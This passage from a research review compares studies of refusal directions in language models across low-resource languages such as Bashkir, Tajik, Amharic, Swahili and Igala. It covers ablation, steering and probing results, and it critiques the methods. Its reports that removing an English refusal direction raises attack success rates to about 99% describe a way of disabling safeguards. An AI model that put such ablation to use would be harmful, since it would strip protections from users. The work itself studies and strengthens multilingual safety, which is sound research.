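The raw figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are hard to read, because the model complied with about nine in ten of them to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

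Δ = (ASR after − ASR before) / (1 − ASR before)

Removing the English direction raised the attack success rate (ASR) on Tajik requests from 0.920 to 0.991, so Δ is (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.89. Most of the few refusals the model still gave in Tajik depended on the English direction. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the ASR on Bashkir requests, so Δ is −1.30.

Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages have no reliable effect on any language. This conclusion fits the Bashkir direction better than the Tajik one. Removing the Tajik direction raised the ASR from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, so it must have captured part of the refusal mechanism. One would still expect the Tajik direction to be noisy, because the procedure derives it from requests that the model is about to refuse, and there are few of those in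 Tajik.

Adding the English direction cut the ASR from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Gemma, it cut the ASR from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Refusal was weak in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, and in each of them the English direction removed a little over half of the compliance.

The cosines suggest less sharing between languages than the interventions do. At layer 30, where the procedure found the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Yet removing the English direction eliminated most of the refusals that remained in Bashkir. When Ivanova compared all layers, Bashkir's similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik's around 20 to 25, so a comparison at layer 30 alone would have missed the similarity.

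These results all come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Persian, checked the translations, and the check was weakest for Bashkir. The ASRs are again rates of non-refusal. In Belarusian, removing the English direction raised the non-refusal rate from 24% to 99% and the rate of harmful answers, a stricter measure, from 16% to 91%.

### Four African languages and the retained component

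Oppong and colleagues built a dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote each question in a more local form. LoDNA pairs each corrected translation with its local version. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the models.

For each language the researchers computed the usual difference of averages, using the activation at the last input token. They then calculated how much of the English difference survives in the other language, a measure they call the signed retained component:

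retained component = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The result equals the cosine multiplied by the length of the second language's difference divided by the length of the English one. If r_en = (3, 4) and the second language's difference is (1.5, 2), the two point in exactly the same direction, but the second language retains only 50%. A negative value means that harmful requests move the activations away from the English direction.

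At layer 16, the literal translations gave these values, in percent:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. Localizing the questions changed each by at most about three points. The one clear exception is Swahili in Llama, with a cosine of 0.46 to English. Native speakers who read the replies also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili.

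Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. They also measured the probability that a model produces one of a fixed list of refusal sentences, which averaged 1.05% for the literal questions and 1.15% for the localized ones. This measure excludes refusals that are worded differently or written in a third language, and Qwen sometimes answered Twi questions in French.

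The harmless prompts are a larger problem because their sources differed by language. The English ones came from a set of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel sentences for translation, and those in the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction set. The Twi difference therefore reflects harm, but also any other difference between a Do-Not-Answer question and a sentence in a translation corpus, such as topic, length and form. Any such mismatch makes the Twi and English differences less similar, even if the model represents harm identically in both languages.

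The mismatch also weakens another finding. The differences for literal and localized questions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other, which the researchers took as a sign that the two versions mean nearly the same to the model. But both differences subtract the same harmless average, so anything that separates that average from both sets of questions appears in both differences and raises their cosine.

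### Individual features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. If refusal worked identically across languages, a feature that accompanies refusal in English should also accompany it in Japanese.

An informal study posted on a web forum tested whether languages share a refusal direction in the small model Gemma-2-2B, using 200 requests translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Dozens of features associated with refusal in English were not associated with it in the other languages. One feature had a coefficient of +0.98 in English but −0.79 in Japanese, where it was associated with answering.

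The study searched about 16,000 features at a 5% significance threshold and followed up those that passed in English. Hundreds could have passed by chance, and those would look weaker when tested again in any language. The judge also read only the first 30 tokens of each reply, which may end before a polite Japanese refusal actually declines the request.

Even if this result were solid, languages could still share a refusal direction. A refusal direction is a sum over many features, and the sum can point the same way in two languages even when the individual features differ. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a more systematic analysis with sparse autoencoders, found that refusal was shared across languages in models whose safety and language features overlap little, but not in models where the features for harmless requests vary more by language than those for harmful ones.

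### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues search all layers for the direction that controls refusal, while Oppong and colleagues report their main figures at layer 16 for every model and language. The Bashkir and Tajik results show that using a fixed layer can be misleading. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also found that results depend on the layer in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. A simple classifier identified which of six languages an activation came from with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, near the output. At layer 11, the harmful-minus-harmless difference in English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

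A low value at layer 16 cannot rule out a higher one a few layers away. Layer 16 is a plausible choice because it is in the middle of Llama and Mistral, and Oppong and colleagues also examined other depths, but with other measures.

In Sarvam-30B, the difference vectors for the Indian languages were also shorter than for English, with lengths of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4. Under Oppong and colleagues' formula, these languages would retain only 53% to 60% of the English direction, despite a cosine of 0.90. Length cannot explain the results for the African languages, though, because their cosines are also close to zero.

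**Which harmful requests.** The filter that Wang and colleagues use keeps only requests the model is about to refuse. It makes sense for finding what controls refusal, but it also means that their non-English directions, and the cosines between them, describe the cases where refusal works. Oppong and colleagues keep every request, including those that the model would happily answer. In a language with hardly any refusals, the two choices produce averages over very different requests. (The filter applies only when extracting a direction. The 572 test requests are unfiltered, so it cannot have inflated the ASRs directly.)

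**Type of harm.** PolyRefuse consists mostly of blunt instructions to do something harmful. Do-Not-Answer also includes questions such as whether a chatbot can prescribe antidepressants, which a good reply might answer with advice instead of a flat refusal. Even within English, the directions that Joad and colleagues computed for different kinds of refusal are far from parallel, and some pairs are nearly at right angles. Llama's Swahili refusal direction, at 0.46, is about as close to its English one as the directions for two kinds of English refusal are to each other. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that a mixed set of questions would make the refusal direction less distinct in any language.

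Kompella and Mahajan paired every harmful prompt with a matching harmless one and translated both, so that topic and form largely cancel out when the two are compared. *Minionese* does the same in 18 languages and is the best check on whether the African results come only from mismatched prompts. It searched three models for up to five refusal directions each, scoring directions higher if they also worked outside English. Only one direction per model carried over to other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful prompts lay 9.7 units further along this direction than harmless ones in English, and 5.3 units further on average in other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 2.8 and 0.75.

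In the lowest-resource group, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, the gap was close to zero in all three models, even though the search had favoured directions that work across languages. So the low-resource failure that Oppong and colleagues describe does not depend on their choice of harmless prompts, although individual values may. *Minionese* also found a gap near zero for Swahili, in the same Llama model where Oppong and colleagues measured their one large exception.

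*Minionese* also trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts in each language and compared their weights with the English ones. The weights for the best-resourced languages were 40 to 65 degrees from the English weights (cosines of about 0.77 to 0.42), and those for the lowest-resource languages were 85 to 90 degrees away. The first range seems to conflict with the near-parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found. A likely reason is that a classifier's weights depend on whichever details happen to separate its training examples, while a difference of averages does not, so the two methods can give different directions for the same activations.

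Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, which models split into many small tokens. Its retained component was positive in Mistral and negative in Llama and Qwen. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), an analysis of nine models and 30 languages, found that Amharic activations behaved differently from those of other languages with similar amounts of data, and that activations in low-resource languages generally lie closer together. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests are also closer together, the difference vector between them will be shorter and noisier, and its cosine similarity with the English vector will be less reliable.

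### What interventions and geometry can each show

Removing a direction tests whether the refusals that occur depend on it. There is strong evidence that they do, now including evidence from Belarusian and, less securely, from the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. But when a model hardly ever refuses in a language, there are few refusals to test.

Adding the English direction is more informative there. It produces refusals for about half of the Tajik requests that would otherwise have succeeded, so the later layers can turn the direction into a refusal even when the conversation is in Tajik. Because the researcher supplies the activation, this cannot show that a harmful Tajik request would activate the direction on its own.

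In principle, a retained component near zero shows that harmful requests do not, on average, push activations along the English direction at that layer. It does not show that the direction would fail to cause refusal if an intervention pushed activations along it. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and call for interventions to test it.

One such test exists for Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found that AdaSteer made Qwen2.5-7B, which has a retained component of −1.2%, refuse most Amharic requests, harmful and harmless alike. Qwen can evidently refuse in Amharic, but it needed external steering to do so.

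## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the harm or failed to act on it, and the reply alone can't show which. In the first case, the model represents the Amharic request much as it represents a harmless one. In the second, its activations mark the request as harmful, but it doesn't refuse. Aziz and colleagues argue that a model without a representation of harm in some language has to learn one, while a model that has one and doesn't refuse may need only a small adjustment.

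### Evidence that models do not recognise the harm

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to recognition. The refusal directions in their study are nearly parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless requests form much less distinct groups outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance to the requests in the other group:

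silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A language's score is the average over its requests. A value near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. A request at distance 4 from its own group and 8 from the other gets 0.5. The table sets the scores at the layer that yields the refusal direction beside the ASRs:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR (%) | Gemma-2-9B, silhouette | Gemma-2-9B, ASR (%) |
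| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 | 0.23 | 56.6 |

English scores highest in Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma's figures fit the recognition account fairly well, since Yoruba has both the lowest score and the most failures. Llama's figures don't fit it, because Yoruba scores well above German, yet Llama complies with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal, with scores of 0.29 for Yoruba and 0.24 for German.

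Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the compactness of the Yoruba groups. Suppose German requests lie at distance 4 from their own group and 5 from the other, which gives a silhouette of 0.2. If the Yoruba distances are 2 and 3, the silhouette is higher, at 0.33, even though both distances are smaller. Because the score is a ratio, it can't show that the Yoruba groups are close together in absolute terms. Absolute distance is what matters if refusal depends on how far a request lies along one particular direction.

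Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, examined how training meant to make models helpful and harmless affects the separation between toxic and non-toxic text in their activations. They gave models from before and after this training 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences per language. They then reduced the final-layer activations to the two dimensions with the most variation and calculated how much of that variation lay between the two groups. For English in Llama-2-7B, the share rose from 0.8% to 61.2% after training. It rose by only 26.9 points in German, 20.0 in Hindi and 10.1 in Chinese.

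The two dimensions captured only about half of the variation, so Verma and Bharadwaj repeated the comparison on ten dimensions in more models. Separation between toxic and non-toxic sentences again increased most in English. The Hindi results were mixed, and in some models the two groups were further apart before training than after it. In a harder test, each non-toxic sentence was a light edit of a toxic one, often changing only a word or two. The groups stayed separate in English but showed no clear difference in Hindi.

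This is good evidence that safety training reshapes activations for English more than for other languages. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because a toxic sentence is not a request, and Verma and Bharadwaj tested no low-resource language. *Minionese* shows the same decline in silhouette scores from better- to worse-resourced languages on actual requests, with the lowest scores, some of them negative, in Guaraní.

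*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) measures how far harmful prompts lie from the region of representation space that harmless prompts occupy. The shortfall in this distance relative to English correlates strongly with the attack success rate. This correlation could arise because the model confuses harmful prompts in low-resource languages with harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but represents the harm more weakly.

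### A signal that separates but falls short

Aziz and colleagues set out to tell these possibilities apart. They first measured refusal of harmful requests in 23 languages, in percent:

| Tier | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average | Average on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 1.1 |
| Medium-resource | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 1.7 |
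| Low-resource | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Refusal rates vary a good deal by language and model within the tiers. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, while in Swahili Gemma refused 86.2% and Qwen 22.9%. The judge was also instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the other 56% of low-resource replies are not all harmful answers. In the human check of low-resource replies, the judge had wrongly counted a reply as a refusal in 32 of the 45 disagreements, which suggests that the low-resource refusal rates are, if anything, too high.

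Next, the researchers pooled activations from the ten high-resource languages and computed one refusal direction from them. They tried removing it at each layer and chose the layer where this most reduced refusals of harmful requests in those languages. This was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two. Refusals therefore depend on this direction, at least in high-resource languages, and it does not merely correlate with harm.

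They then scored the harmfulness of every request in the other languages along the same direction, and used the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) to measure how well the score separates harmful from harmless requests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

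A high AUC and a low refusal rate can coexist because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Refusal seems to depend on their level. Take a made-up model that refuses whenever the score exceeds 4:

| Language | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-resourced | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
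| Poorly resourced | 2, 3, 3.5 | 0, 1, 2.5 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 |

In the second row, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so a classifier with a threshold near 2 would do well. The model's own threshold is still 4, and it refuses nothing.

Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift in all three models. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. When they added the direction at increasing strengths, refusal recovered in many low-resource settings. It peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource languages, as one would expect if the low-resource requests start further from the threshold.

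A downward shift in scores can't be the full explanation, though. It would make models refuse harmless requests less often, but they refuse them about nine times as often in the low-resource tier as in the high-resource one. Qwen rarely refused requests in Amharic, and it refused harmless ones slightly more often than harmful ones. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. In some of these cases, the model may have declined because it did not understand the request.

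### Whether the score measures harm

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose training set. They differ from the harmful requests in topic, wording and length, so a classifier could separate the two sets without detecting harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this objection in ten languages. They trained a classifier on the activations for English requests and applied it to the other languages without adjusting it. In the easy condition, the harmful requests came from AdvBench, which supplies many of PolyRefuse's harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest, an English set of 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. (Balani and Panda at one point describe the 200 as safe too, apparently by mistake.)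 A classifier that saw only the length of each prompt reached an AUC of 0.69 in the easy condition and 0.53 in the hard one. The classifiers trained on activations gave these AUCs:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
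| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Results in the easy condition reproduce the finding of Aziz and colleagues. In the hard condition, the classifier's AUC falls by a fifth in Swahili and Telugu and is barely above chance in Amharic. The 95% interval for Qwen in Amharic, 0.50 to 0.60, includes chance.

Bad translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured the overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, yet in Qwen the AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in Arabic and Vietnamese. This check can miss translation errors, because XSTest relies on words with two senses, such as "killing" a computer process. If the translation uses the violent sense, the word may well come back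 into English as "killing", so the overlap stays high even though the prompt's meaning has changed.

Languages that the model's tokenizer splits into more tokens per word also tended to lose more AUC. Qwen needs about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and about one for Mandarin. But Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen and loses far less AUC. Resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect once tokens per word and translation quality were controlled for. With nine languages besides English, the data can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of resource tier.

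The choice of layer for the classifier may account for some of the drop. Balani and Panda used the layer where it worked best in English, which was layer 23 of 28 for Qwen in the hard condition. Kompella and Mahajan's results on Sarvam-30B suggest that activations become more language-specific again near the output, so a middle layer might have transferred better. I therefore treat 0.56 for Amharic as a low estimate of what the model represents.

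Even so, the results weaken the case that models recognise harm but fail to act on it. A model that can tell Amharic requests about crime from Amharic requests about recipes may still be unable to make the finer distinctions that sensible refusal requires.

*Minionese* also controls for wording by pairing each harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. It trains a separate classifier in each language, which Balani and Panda did not do. The classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all but the lowest-resource group of languages, and near chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Harm was detectable in Swahili, yet Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful Swahili prompts. The paper calls such cases subthreshold activation, meaning that a signal of harm is present but doesn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

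The Swahili activations therefore differ between harmful and harmless prompts, although a classifier trained on English detects the difference less easily. This doesn't prove that the model uses the difference. The harmful and harmless versions still contain different words, and a classifier trained on Swahili examples can learn to detect those words whether or not any later layer responds to them. The direction found by Aziz and colleagues is better evidence that the model uses such information, because it causes refusals in other languages. But it is worse evidence about harm, because the harmless requests in their study were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. No study has yet combined their causal test with closely matched harmless requests in low-resource languages.

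Low AUCs are also ambiguous, because most of these studies read the activation at the end of the prompt. Balani and Panda cite Doda (2026), who found that classifiers reading the last token miss evidence of harm that appears at earlier tokens and fades before the end. A score near chance in Yoruba could mean that the model never represented the harm, or that it represented the harm at earlier tokens but no longer did at the end.

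### Requests that stay unrefused after steering

If lower scores were the only problem, raising them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this with their conditional steering, after calibrating its classifier on a few examples from the target language. A harmful request can then go unrefused in two ways. The classifier may miss it, or the model may fail to refuse although the direction has been added. The table gives both as a percentage of all harmful requests in the six low-resource languages:

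| Model | Missed by the classifier | Direction added, still no refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic only | 15.7 | 52.1 |

In Gemma, adding the direction to a harmful request almost always produced a refusal. The remaining failures were requests that the classifier had misclassified as harmless, and a better threshold might catch many of these. Qwen and Llama failed to refuse about a quarter of all harmful requests even though the direction had been added. In Amharic, Qwen failed in this way on more than half of the harmful requests, although the classifier had labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests correctly.

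A low harmfulness score alone doesn't explain those cases. The steering may also have been too weak. The researchers chose its strength using scores in high-resource languages and applied it to every low-resource language, although their experiment had shown that low-resource languages need stronger steering. AdaSteer, which sets the strength separately for each request, made Qwen refuse most Amharic requests, harmful and harmless, so stronger steering would probably have produced refusals for many of the 52.1%.

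Another possible reason is that Qwen writes Amharic badly. Native speakers who read its replies for Oppong and colleagues reported severe corruption of the script and switches into Chinese and Japanese. Under the judge's instructions, an unreadable refusal counts as a non-refusal. In such a reply, the model has neither failed to recognise the harm nor failed to act on it in the sense that matters for safety.

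The strongest evidence that models recognise harm but fail to act on it comes from IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Without steering, Qwen refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Aziz and colleagues' classifier missed only about 5%. It missed 2.4% to 3.3% of requests about specifically Indonesian sensitivities, so unfamiliar local content did not make the harm harder to detect. But even after the direction was added, Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% of these requests and Llama 49.8%, compared with 8.2% for Gemma.

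The miss rate must be considered alongside false alarms, and the harmless requests here again came from PolyRefuse. These figures show a large gap between what a classifier can detect and what the models do. They probably overstate how many replies were harmful, though, because IndoSafety also includes requests about misinformation and over-reliance on chatbots, where a careful answer may be better than a refusal.

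### Swahili and Amharic in both studies

Oppong and colleagues, who found that African languages retain almost none of the English refusal direction, tested two of the same models as Aziz and colleagues in two of the same languages. The table puts their results beside the refusal rates:

| Model and language | Refusal of harmful requests (%), Aziz and colleagues | Retained English component (%), Oppong and colleagues |
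| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4 | −1.2 |

Llama refuses more often in the language that retains more of the English direction. In Qwen, refusal rates differ between the languages even though the retained components are practically equal.

The two accounts conflict more sharply over separation. With a negative retained component, a classifier using the English direction would do no better than chance, but Aziz and colleagues report AUCs well above chance in every language. The choice of layer might explain the conflict in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It is unlikely to explain it in Qwen, where the layers were 15 and 16.

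The remaining differences are in how the studies computed the direction and which requests they used. Aziz and colleagues averaged over ten languages, which should cancel some peculiarities of English, and used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues computed the direction from English alone and took their harmless prompts from different sources in different languages, which can hide a shared signal. Their additional test suggests that it did. A classifier trained on English gave fairly high probabilities of harm to Amharic requests in some layers of Qwen, and to Swahili requests in Mistral, although the average differences in those languages hardly aligned with English.

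Oppong and colleagues interpret some failures as cases where the model recognised harm but did not act on it. They cite a Swahili exchange in which Mistral agreed to help find a buyer for stolen goods, and argue that the model clearly understood the request. But according to the comment printed beside the exchange, the model's understanding was limited, so the example is weak evidence for their interpretation.

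For Swahili, the measurements fit a harm signal that is present but too weak or too differently placed to trigger refusal reliably. Its AUC stays near 0.8 even against harmless look-alikes, and Gemma already refuses most harmful Swahili requests without intervention. Amharic in Qwen looks more like a mixture of failing to recognise harm and failing to act on it. The signal is strong when the harmless requests are easy to distinguish from harmful ones but nearly disappears when they are not. Adding the direction also often fails to produce a refusal, so correcting the model's threshold would probably close only part of the gap.

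## Steering with a direction taken from English or other well-resourced languages

If harmful requests in a low-resource language score slightly too low to trigger refusal, the easiest fix is to raise their scores while the model runs. This requires no retraining, and the steering direction can come from a language in which the model already refuses. But harmless requests pass through the same layers, so steering can make the model refuse them too.

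Suppose a hypothetical model refuses every request that scores 5 or more. In some low-resource language, three harmful requests score 3.5, 4 and 4.5, so the model answers all of them. Five harmless requests average 0.5, but one of them, a question about rat poison, scores 2.5.

| Request | Score | 3 added to every request | 3 added only to requests above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three harmful requests | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 6.5, 7, 7.5 (refused) | 6.5, 7, 7.5 (refused) |
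| Four ordinary harmless requests | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 (answered) | −0.5 to 0.5 (answered) |
| Question about rat poison | 2.5 | 5.5 (refused) | 2.5 (answered) |

Adding 3 to every score repairs refusal but also makes the model refuse the rat-poison question. A gate at 3 avoids this by adding only to scores already above 3.

A smaller push would also have worked here. Adding 2 to every score raises the harmful requests to at least 5.5 but the rat-poison question only to 4.5. Adding a constant to every score is equivalent to lowering the threshold by the same amount, so some constant will work whenever all the harmful requests score above all the harmless ones. In practice, the right constant differs between languages, and real models have no sharp cutoff, so any push makes them a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. A gate makes it possible to choose which requests to steer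 separately from how hard to steer them. It can also use information in the activation other than the score.

The direction should come from a language in which the model refuses fairly reliably, since Ivanova found that directions from strongly misaligned languages transferred poorly. Pooling several languages with reliable refusals can help. Aziz and colleagues found that removing a direction averaged over ten high-resource languages reduced refusals more than removing the English direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about as much in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that a handful of examples in the low-resource language were usually more useful for adjusting the borrowed direction's threshold than for computing a new direction, when the goal was to classify requests. The new direction improved as they added examples.

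### Raising every request to a minimum score

Wang and colleagues steered by adding a fixed multiple of the direction. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, clamps the score instead. The direction r̂ comes from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, and the method, LSR-Anchoring, changes an activation x at one layer as follows:

x′ = x + max(0, α − x · r̂) r̂

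Here α is a minimum score, whereas in plain addition it was the amount to add. The method raises any request's score that is below α to α and leaves higher scores unchanged.

Clamping can't help in the made-up model because it gives all the low-scoring requests the same score, whether they are harmful or harmless. With α at 5 or above, the model refuses every request, and with α below 5, it refuses no additional requests. If clamping is selective in a real model, that has to come from the rest of the activation, which the clamp doesn't change and later layers still use.

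Faruna tested four models on Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, with Swahili and Arabic as further comparisons. Igala has over two million speakers in north-central Nigeria, and earlier safety research had not covered it. Each language had 100 harmful prompts (90 in Igala), and 50 harmless prompts served as a control. The main measure is the gain, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts with steering minus the rate without it.

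Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, with 100 points in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. A 100-point gain means the model refused none of the prompts without steering and all of them with it. Mistral-7B gained 75 points in Igala while refusing 6% of harmless prompts, and 25 points in Yoruba while refusing 8%. Llama-3-8B gained 80 to 82 points in all four languages, but it also refused 98% of harmless prompts in Hausa and 100% in the other three.

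Qwen2.5-7B is the only model for which Faruna gives a full set of results with harmless refusals. At the strongest setting, α = 70, they work out as follows, in percent:

| Language | Harmful refused, unsteered | Harmful refused, steered | Harmless refused, steered | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
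| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hausa has the largest gain in the table, 51 points, but almost no selectivity, because the steered model also refuses half of the harmless prompts. Clamping helped in Igbo and Igala. Faruna's summary states that refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen stay below 8%, but at this setting that is true only of Igala and Arabic, not of the other four languages.

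The Llama-3.1-70B results can't be checked in the same way, because Faruna did not measure that model's refusals of harmless prompts. Faruna cites "near-zero" KL divergence between its outputs with and without steering as evidence that its abilities survived. But the reported values are 3.53 for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala, both above the study's limit of 2.5. Llama-3-8B, which refused almost everything, had values between 4.4 and 6.5 in the four Nigerian languages. The 70B model's gains of 96 to 100 points might therefore reflect well-targeted refusal, or a model that refuses most things in those languages.

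### What counted as a refusal

A single annotator sorted 128 of the steered replies into genuine refusals and replies that only expressed uncertainty about the language. For Llama-3.1-70B, 92% of the supposed refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, replies about language uncertainty were more common, so Faruna treats the small models' gains as upper bounds. Such replies keep harmful content from the user, but an Igala speaker asking an ordinary question may get one too. The split between the two kinds is itself uncertain, because one annotator labelled only 128 replies across several models and languages.

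For Llama-3-8B, Faruna also tried a more targeted direction, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder that was active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. The gains were 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba, and the model's output shifted much less than under the original method. This is probably an improvement, since the original clamp made the model useless, but its size is unclear because Faruna never counted refusals of harmless prompts under this variant. Faruna reports them as zero, arguing that a KL divergence below 1.0 rules out mass refusal, but the KL divergence was 2.35 for Igbo and 1.35 for Igala.

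Other figures conflict too. The text gives the Igala gain for this variant as 84 points, but the tables give it as 62. The higher figure comes from a stronger setting whose KL divergence exceeded the study's limit, which may be why the tables omit it. For the original clamp on Llama-3-8B, the unsteered refusal rate plus the gain exceeds 100% in four of the six languages. Igbo, for example, starts at 30% and gains 80 points. The rates and gains must come from different runs or different ways of counting.

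The evidence that steering barely reduces general ability is also weaker than it appears. Faruna states that MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.35 points at any effective strength, but Mistral-7B lost 0.98 points. The MMLU test used α = 2 for Mistral, whose refusal gains came at α = 25, and strengths up to 40 for Qwen, whose best refusal results came at 70. MMLU is also in English, so it wouldn't reveal damage to the models' Igala.

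Faruna also proposes that steering will work in languages where the unsteered model refuses between about 10% and 65% of harmful prompts, but the study's own results don't follow this rule. Qwen started at 2% in Igala and gained 49 points, and Llama-3.1-70B must have started at zero in the two languages where it gained 100.

### Arabic

In Arabic, the clamp made models refuse less. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate fell by 20 points, and Qwen's fell from 11% to 1%. With the sparse-autoencoder variant, Llama-3-8B's rate fell by 48 points at the setting in the tables and by 83 at a stronger one. According to the abstract of *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Llama-3 already refused 80% to 90% of harmful Arabic prompts without steering, so it had little to gain, but this wasn't true of Qwen. Faruna concludes that safety in Arabic occupies a different region of activation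 space and warns against using the method in Arabic.

This conflicts with the findings of Wang and colleagues, whose 14 languages include Arabic. The English direction transferred well to every language they tested except Yoruba, which is the kind of language in which Faruna reports success.

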